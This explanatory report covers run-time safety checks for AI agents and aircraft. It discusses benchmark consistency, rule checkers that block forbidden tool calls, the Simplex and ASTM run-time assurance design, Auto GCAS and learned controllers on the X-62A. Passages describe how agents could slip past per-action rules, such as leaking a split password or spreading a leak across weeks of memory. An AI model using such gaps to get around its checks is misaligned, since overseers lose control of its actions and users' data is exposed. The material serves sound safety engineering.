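### Consistency on simple questions

Some of an agent's inconsistency comes from the model itself. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this with questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 groups of four similar questions and asked 18 models each question six times, without tools or memory.

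The main score, estimated from the six runs, is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly on each of four attempts. For example, if a model gets a question right in five of the six runs, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four answers are entirely correct, so the question scores one third.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct if errors were independent |
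|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The last column is the single-try score raised to the 16th power, and the actual scores are much higher than this because errors cluster on certain questions. GPT-6.2 Astra gained almost nothing from extra tries, so most of its errors were on questions it got wrong every time. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got right.

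The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter score. Mistakes in reading images accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

These figures probably exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. They also tested one question from each group on four people and dropped the group if fewer than three answered correctly. Even on the remaining questions, individual people were right only 90.8% of the time, and nobody measured whether the same person would be right every time. Still, an agent may make dozens of model calls in one task, and even a 1% error rate per call would leave only a 61% chance of 50 correct calls in a row.

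### Rules that check each action

Since nobody can test an agent with every possible memory, developers also check its actions as it runs. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a language for writing such checks as rules. Each rule has an event that triggers it, conditions to check and a response. For example, before any money transfer, a rule could check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, pause the transfer until the user confirms it.

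The researchers gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, 30 of each of 25 kinds. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The paper reports over 90%, which probably leaves out two kinds of instruction where no rule fired because the agent's code did not contain the flaw in question. Without those, the share is 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them, about one in six, to be harmless.

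In tests with a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task, but the robot completed slightly fewer safe tasks, 54.3% instead of 58.6%. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the risks they were testing, so the result doesn't show how well the rules would handle a hazard nobody had listed.

OpenAI's o1, a language model, also wrote rules from examples. In cases outside those examples, its rules caught 87% of the risky code and 96% of the robot's risky tasks. Some rules were too narrow, such as one about deleting important files that recognised only the files in the examples. Others were too broad, such as one that banned the robot from pouring anything, which would stop it from watering a houseplant.

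*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a more recent system, has computer-checked proofs that its decisions follow its rules. The researchers turned part of the written policies in τ²-bench into 45 rules and tested five models. The agents made at least 33 forbidden tool calls that changed the database when they ran without the rules, and none when they ran with them.

Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9%, or to 70.9% when the system also reported to the agent which rule it had broken. The system stopped 1,702 calls, 164 of them only because two of the rules were stricter than the benchmark's policy. The share of conversations with policy violations, as judged by a language model, fell from 9.7% to about 6%. Violations remained partly because the rules covered only what a program could check in a tool call. The judge's figures are approximate because it was also one of the models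 under test.

Strict rules can make an agent much less useful. In a second test, the agents could read data but had no permission to change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

False alarms often occur because a rule lacks access to relevant information. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examined 22 runs with false alarms. In 15, the user had approved a recipient in ordinary text, but the checker used only a formal list. The other seven involved ambiguous policies, such as an airline policy that did not specify what happens to free checked bags when a passenger moves to a cheaper cabin.

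*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports that its rules raised no false alarms on 49 actions from the airline tasks in τ²-bench. But these actions came from the benchmark's reference solutions, which are tidier than real conversations.

### What a rule on one action guarantees

Sankar and colleagues prove that no call runs unless the rules permit it. This protects the outside world only if every call that could change something goes through the checker, the checker has accurate data, and the rules forbid the right things.

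The guarantee that the agent cannot make a forbidden call holds even if its notes are misleading, so engineers don't have to test the rule with every possible set of notes. But it holds only if the checker does not treat the notes as evidence. If the agent has noted that a customer approved a refund, the checker has to look for the approval in a record that the agent cannot edit.

But a permitted action can still be wrong. A rule might check that a meeting room is free and large enough, and Room B would pass.

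### Harm spread over several actions

*SafetyDrift* (2026) gives an example of a harmful sequence of acceptable steps. An agent is allowed to read internal documents and send emails, but if it reads a document containing passwords and then sends an email, it could leak them. A rule applied to each action separately permits both actions.

The rules of Sankar and colleagues can refer to earlier actions, requiring that something happened immediately before, happened at some point, or has remained true since a certain event. A rule could require an agent to look up an order before changing it, or limit total spending to $100 so that the agent can't get around a limit on single payments by making several small ones. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) shows that if a history obeys such rules and the checker permits the next call, the longer history obeys them too. An empty history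 breaks no such rule, so the agent's whole history obeys them.

Deciding what to forbid is difficult. Banning all emails after the agent reads a confidential document would prevent the leak but also block harmless messages. Searching each email for the exact passwords would let more messages through but miss a password that the agent had split in two. Developers also can't list every harmful combination of tool calls. The agents in Sankar and colleagues' test had 43 tools, which allow about 147 million sequences of five calls, even ignoring what each call contains.

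Lasting memory makes this harder, because the steps may be weeks apart. An agent might read the document in March, save a summary that includes a password, and use the summary in an email in May. A rule that covers one conversation would apply only to the email. To catch the leak, the checker would have to record which documents contributed to each note and carry that information over whenever the agent combines or rewrites notes. More and more notes would then count as confidential, including many that contain nothing secret, and the checker would block more harmless emails.

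## Run-time safety monitors on aircraft

Run-time assurance pairs a monitor with a trusted backup, which takes control when the main software nears an unsafe state. The backup supplies safe commands to replace those the monitor rejects, because the aircraft keeps moving even when a command is blocked. By contrast, a program can block an office agent's forbidden tool call and leave everything as it was.

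In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed Simplex, an influential design for run-time safety monitoring. An unverified controller, such as a neural network, normally flies the aircraft. A simple monitor watches the aircraft and hands control to a verified backup before recovery becomes impossible. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but not the main controller, whose behaviour can vary between runs and which can even learn in flight.

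### When to switch

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at 10 metres per second. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and half a second passes between the monitor's decision and the start of braking. With speed v, delay t and braking rate a, the distance it needs is

v × t + v² / (2a) = 5 + 10 = 15 metres

The monitor must therefore switch at least 15 metres from the wall. At 20 metres per second, the distance rises to 50 metres.

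The 15-metre figure assumes that the monitor checks continuously and that the robot's speed stays constant during the delay. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel a metre between checks, so the threshold has to be 16 metres. If the main controller is still in charge during the delay and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the robot reaches 11 metres per second and needs 17.35 metres, even with continuous checks. Engineers have to allow for the worst the main controller could do before the backup takes over, but they don't have to predict what it will do.

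A monitor that checks only the current distance between aircraft would switch too late. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two aircraft flying in formation, where the second is still at the minimum permitted distance from the first but is closing too fast to avoid a collision.

### Ground collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

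The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), one of the best-tested examples of run-time assurance, monitors human pilots. It stops them from flying undamaged fighter aircraft into the ground, which can happen when a pilot is distracted, disoriented or unconscious. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), ground collisions account for about half of F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths. The Air Force introduced the system on some F-16s in 2014 and on the F-35 in 2019.

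Auto GCAS uses GPS and a digital map of the terrain to predict whether the aircraft will hit the ground. If a crash is imminent, the flight controls roll the aircraft upright and pull up, as Doby explained in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (2014). The system waits until the last instant to avoid interrupting pilots who are flying low on purpose.

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness during a turn of more than 8 g. While his instructor called on him to recover, his aircraft fell within seconds from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet, before Auto GCAS pulled it up.

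AFRL counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, with the most recent case in July 2020. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and *Auto GCAS*, by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. These cases are good evidence that the recovery works in real emergencies, but they don't show how often the system has intervened needlessly or failed to intervene.

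Collisions between aircraft are harder to prevent because no map shows where the other aircraft are. AFRL successfully flight-tested a combined system in 2017, but could not put it into service without a fast, encrypted data link for aircraft to share their positions.

### The ASTM standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) sets engineering requirements for this arrangement. The current edition, F3269-21, replaced one from 2017, and ASTM lists it as active. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, writing while the revision was under way, give an earlier title that covered only the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft. The current edition is still meant mainly for unmanned aircraft but allows other uses.

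The standard calls the main controller a "complex function", which can be any component that nobody has developed to accepted aviation standards such as DO-178C. In its ground-collision example, the complex function is the pilot. The other parts need as much assurance as the aircraft's safety assessment demands:

- An input manager checks sensor data before the other parts use them.
- A safety monitor chooses which controller is in charge.
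- A switch passes on the output of that controller and no other.
- One or more recovery functions serve as backups.

The designer sets two limits. The outer limit marks the edge of what is safe, and crossing it means the whole system has failed. The monitor switches to a backup at an inner limit, called the trigger threshold. For the robot, the outer limit is the wall and the trigger threshold is 16 metres from it.

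A backup may bring the aircraft back inside the threshold, after which the main controller can resume. It may instead keep the aircraft between the two limits indefinitely, which is still safe. If the backup can't do either, the system fails.

The designer must also work out in which situations the protection applies. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the situations that each backup can handle, and M₁, M₂ and so on are those in which each monitor can detect trouble, the system covers

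(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

At least one backup and at least one monitor must therefore work. Suppose a drone has one backup that lands it on flat ground and another that flies it home if the battery is more than 30% full. If the drone is over a lake with 20% of its battery left, it can use neither backup, so it is outside the system's coverage even if its monitor works perfectly. The standard requires designers to ensure that the system operates only within its coverage.

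ASTM expects the arrangement to let manufacturers upgrade the main controller after certification with fewer changes to the approval, which would help with software that changes often. But the standard describes an architecture and does not certify anything. When ASTM wrote it, regulators had no accepted guidance for certifying commercial drones with such controllers.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A

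The X-62A is a modified F-16 on which the US Air Force Test Pilot School tests experimental flight controls. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's own monitor, which dates from the 1990s, checks more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot.

Machine-learning agents began flying the X-62A under this protection in late 2022. In 2023, they flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

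The team kept the safety trips unchanged while it modified the agents. Chief test pilot Bill Gray told The Air Current that this was "hugely important" and that every test was no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight. This is a practical advantage of run-time assurance, since nobody could have verified each new version of the agents to the usual standard between flights. But Kohler doesn't report how often the automatic trips activated, so we can't tell how much of the safety came from the agents rather than the monitor.

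A safety trip interrupts whatever the aircraft is doing and needs a pilot on board. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative called a filter, which changes the main controller's commands just enough to keep the aircraft safe. They planned a test in which a filter would supervise a neural network, backed up by the safety trips and then by a safety pilot.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, flew a related system, called Guardrails, on the X-62A in September 2024. Its backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. The software repeatedly simulates this turn from the aircraft's current state and calculates the smallest margin, h, that would remain before the aircraft crossed a limit. It then blends the two sets of commands:

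command = (1 − λ) × main controller's command + λ × backup's command

λ = e^(−βh)

The designer chooses β, which sets how early the backup begins to act. If β is 0.01 per foot, λ, the backup's share of the command, is 1 at the limit, about 0.37 with a margin of 100 feet and less than 0.01 with 500 feet. Suppose that with 100 feet left, the pilot commands 0.5 g to push the nose down and the backup commands 1.5 g. The aircraft receives about 0.87 g, so it still curves downwards, but more gently.

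Singletary and colleagues prove that this keeps the modelled aircraft within its limits. The backup has full control at the edge of the safe region, and the simulation has already shown that the backup is safe from there. The proof does not require repeatable behaviour from the main controller, which may give different commands at different times as long as they don't change too sharply when the aircraft's state changes slightly.

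Over five flights and 14 tests, pilots tried to break limits on altitude, location and g-force. The aircraft stayed between its floor of 18,700 feet and its ceiling of 22,700 feet, and never left its permitted area. It did exceed the g-force limits by fractions of a g, because the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the model, which treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind.

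The flights revealed other weaknesses. The aircraft bounced gently near its altitude limits as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. Guardrails also began to act rather far from the floor. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which the filter did not prevent because it protects only against dangers its designers have listed. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on the aircraft's pitch and on the angle at which its wings meet the air.

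A human was flying in these tests, so they are better evidence about the filter than about learned controllers. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports simulations in which a neural network flew a detailed model of the X-62A under a similar filter. The researchers had to tune the filter to prevent violations, so a proof for a simple model did not remove the need to test on a more detailed one.

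Flights with learned controllers have continued. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* reports that an AI agent carried out 27 practice interceptions in eight flights. A separate campaign tested new constraints for keeping AI within limits that operators set, but the article gives no results for them. DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, announced in July that an AI agent was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with a person supervising.

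### What a monitor can decide

A monitor checks a property against only the events recorded so far. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) defines three possible verdicts: true if every possible continuation of the record satisfies the property, false if no continuation does, and undecided otherwise.

| Property | Can a finite record prove it true? | Can a finite record prove it false? |
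|---|---|---|
| The aircraft never goes below 1,000 feet | No | Yes, at the first moment below |
| The aircraft eventually lands | Yes, when it lands | No |
| The aircraft lands within three hours | Yes | Yes |
| The drone keeps returning to its charger, for ever | No | No |

No run-time monitor can refute the requirement "eventually lands", because however long an aircraft has been in the air, it could still land later. Adding a time limit lets a monitor detect a violation, but someone has to choose the limit, and a monitor with a three-hour limit will report a violation if the aircraft lands safely one minute late.

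Run-time assurance works best for properties that can fail at a definite moment, because the monitor can switch to a backup controller before then. It is less useful for ensuring that the aircraft completes its task, since a backup that circles indefinitely can obey every altitude limit without completing a delivery. Proofs made before flight can cover all future behaviour, including whether the task is eventually completed. For example, *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes formal analysis aimed at proving that a neural network would eventually dock one satellite with another from anywhere in a given region.

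A monitor can decide some properties after certain events but not after others. Suppose a drone must either start with a delivery and eventually drop its parcel, or start with a patrol and keep returning to its charger for ever. If it starts with a delivery, the monitor can report success when the parcel drops, but if it starts with a patrol, the monitor can never report success or failure.

Monitoring tools usually exclude properties whose monitors can reach a state from which no verdict is possible. Ferrando and Cardoso propose partial monitors, which check such a property until they reach one of these states and then stop, freeing memory and processor time. A tool can find these states in advance by searching the monitor's states. Partial monitors are useful on a small robot, provided that they report when they have stopped. Otherwise, operators might take the absence of warnings to mean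 that nothing is wrong.

### The monitor's own memory

A monitor needs only the current altitude to check that an aircraft never goes below 1,000 feet, but it has to store all the unanswered requests to check that every request gets its own answer. Suppose a program sends 100 requests a second and the monitor stores 16 bytes for each. If the receiver fails and answers none of them, a monitor with one megabyte for the list runs out of memory in under 11 minutes because of the fault it should detect.

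With a ten-second deadline and a limit on how fast requests arrive, no more than 1,000 requests can be open before the monitor reports a violation, so 16 kilobytes of memory are enough. If one answer can settle all earlier requests, the monitor needs only a single yes-or-no value to record whether any request is waiting.

NASA's Copilot, a language for writing monitors, avoids lists that grow. Goodloe, Munoz and Perez explain in *Formal Methods for Space at NASA Langley* that Copilot reads values at regular intervals and translates each property into C code for systems with strict deadlines. The code uses a fixed amount of memory and does the same amount of work for each sample.

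In their example, a monitor turns off a heater if the temperature has risen by more than 25 degrees at each of the last four samples. Readings of 10, 40, 70, 100 and 130 would trigger it at the last reading. The monitor needs to store only the previous temperature and a few yes-or-no results, however long the mission lasts. But it would miss a spike that began and ended between two samples, and a single jump of 100 degrees would not trigger it.

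R2U2, a monitor that NASA researchers developed for unmanned aircraft, can run on a separate chip so that it doesn't slow the flight software. It can check statements about the future, such as "an answer arrives within ten seconds". Each such statement must have a time limit, which lets engineers calculate in advance how much memory the monitor needs. But the monitor may have to wait the full ten seconds for a verdict, which is too late if the backup has to act within one second.

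With either tool, an engineer who wants to track individual requests has to set a maximum number of them in advance and decide what happens when the table is full. Treating a full table as a violation is usually safest, since a full table suggests that something has already gone wrong.

### Misleading data and missing backups

A correct monitor can still make the wrong decision if its data are wrong. If GPS gives Auto GCAS the wrong position, the system compares the aircraft's path with the wrong hills. To catch such errors, ASTM's input manager rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and compares measurements with each other. For example, a heading of due east conflicts with a series of positions that lead north. These checks are worthwhile, but they can't help much if only one sensor can detect the danger.

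A safe backup may also not exist. The robot can stop, but an aircraft that turns at speed V and bank angle φ needs a radius of

R = V² / (g × tan φ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 metres per second and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.35 kilometres, so a half-turn takes up 4.7 kilometres of width. In a valley 3 kilometres wide, the level turn that Guardrails uses would hit the side.

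Designers can provide several backup manoeuvres, such as a climb as well as a turn, and keep the aircraft out of places where none of them works. This approach is sound for a drone that inspects fields, but less so for an aircraft whose job requires it to fly through a valley where no backup works. The backup must also suit the fault. The Spirit rover responded to a fault by restarting, which prolonged its failure.

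The backup and the monitor also need protection from the main controller. If they share its computer, a faulty controller could use up the processor's time or overwrite their memory, as a science program did to the planner on the EO-1 satellite. ASTM recommends partitioning, which keeps programs from interfering with each other.

### The cost of switching too early

A small chance of a false alarm on each check becomes a large chance over many checks. A monitor that checks 20 times a second makes 72,000 checks in an hour. If each has a one-in-100,000 chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in the hour is about 51%. False alarms were also why Uber's car in Tempe had the one-second braking delay.

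Auto GCAS reduces needless interventions by acting as late as possible, which leaves little room for error in its map or prediction. Guardrails makes early interventions gentler, but this contributed to the bouncing. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bouncing by giving the backup more control near the limits, but they decided that the pilot should keep some control there.

A monitor with one threshold can also switch rapidly between the main controller and the backup. The designer can prevent this by making the backup keep control until the danger has clearly passed. The robot's backup might take over 16 metres from an obstacle but return control only at 30 metres. The main controller then spends less time in charge, which is acceptable if switches are rare.

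### Assumptions made before the journey

The robot's 16-metre threshold is correct only if its brakes work as expected and the obstacle stays still. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues, 2016) allows for moving obstacles by adding the distance the fastest expected obstacle could cover while the robot stops. The example robot takes 2.5 seconds to stop, including the delay, so obstacles approaching at up to 2 metres per second add 5 metres. Ignoring the gap between checks, the threshold rises from 15 metres to 20.

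If an obstacle approaches at 4 metres per second instead, 20 metres is not enough. The robot is still moving at about 4 metres per second when they collide, even though the monitor switched where its designers intended.

Aniculaesei and colleagues therefore add a monitor for the assumption itself. They use a model checker to verify a simulated delivery robot, assuming a maximum speed for obstacles. During the drive, the monitor compares this maximum with the speeds the robot observes, and the robot goes into a safe state if an obstacle is faster. This is a good use of a monitor because it shows when the earlier proof no longer applies. However, the robot has to detect the faster obstacle in time, which in the example means at least 25 metres away. Their safety property also covers only collisions while the robot is moving, so an obstacle may still run into it after it has stopped.

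The main controller's behaviour can also depend on the monitor. In the Air Force's satellite research, Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues found that neural networks trained with run-time assurance came to rely on it to take over in risky situations. Penalising each intervention during training made the networks more likely to behave safely without it.

This matters because no backup is perfect, and a worse controller gives the backup more chances to fail, as with an imperfect plan checker. ASTM therefore advises designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed controller.
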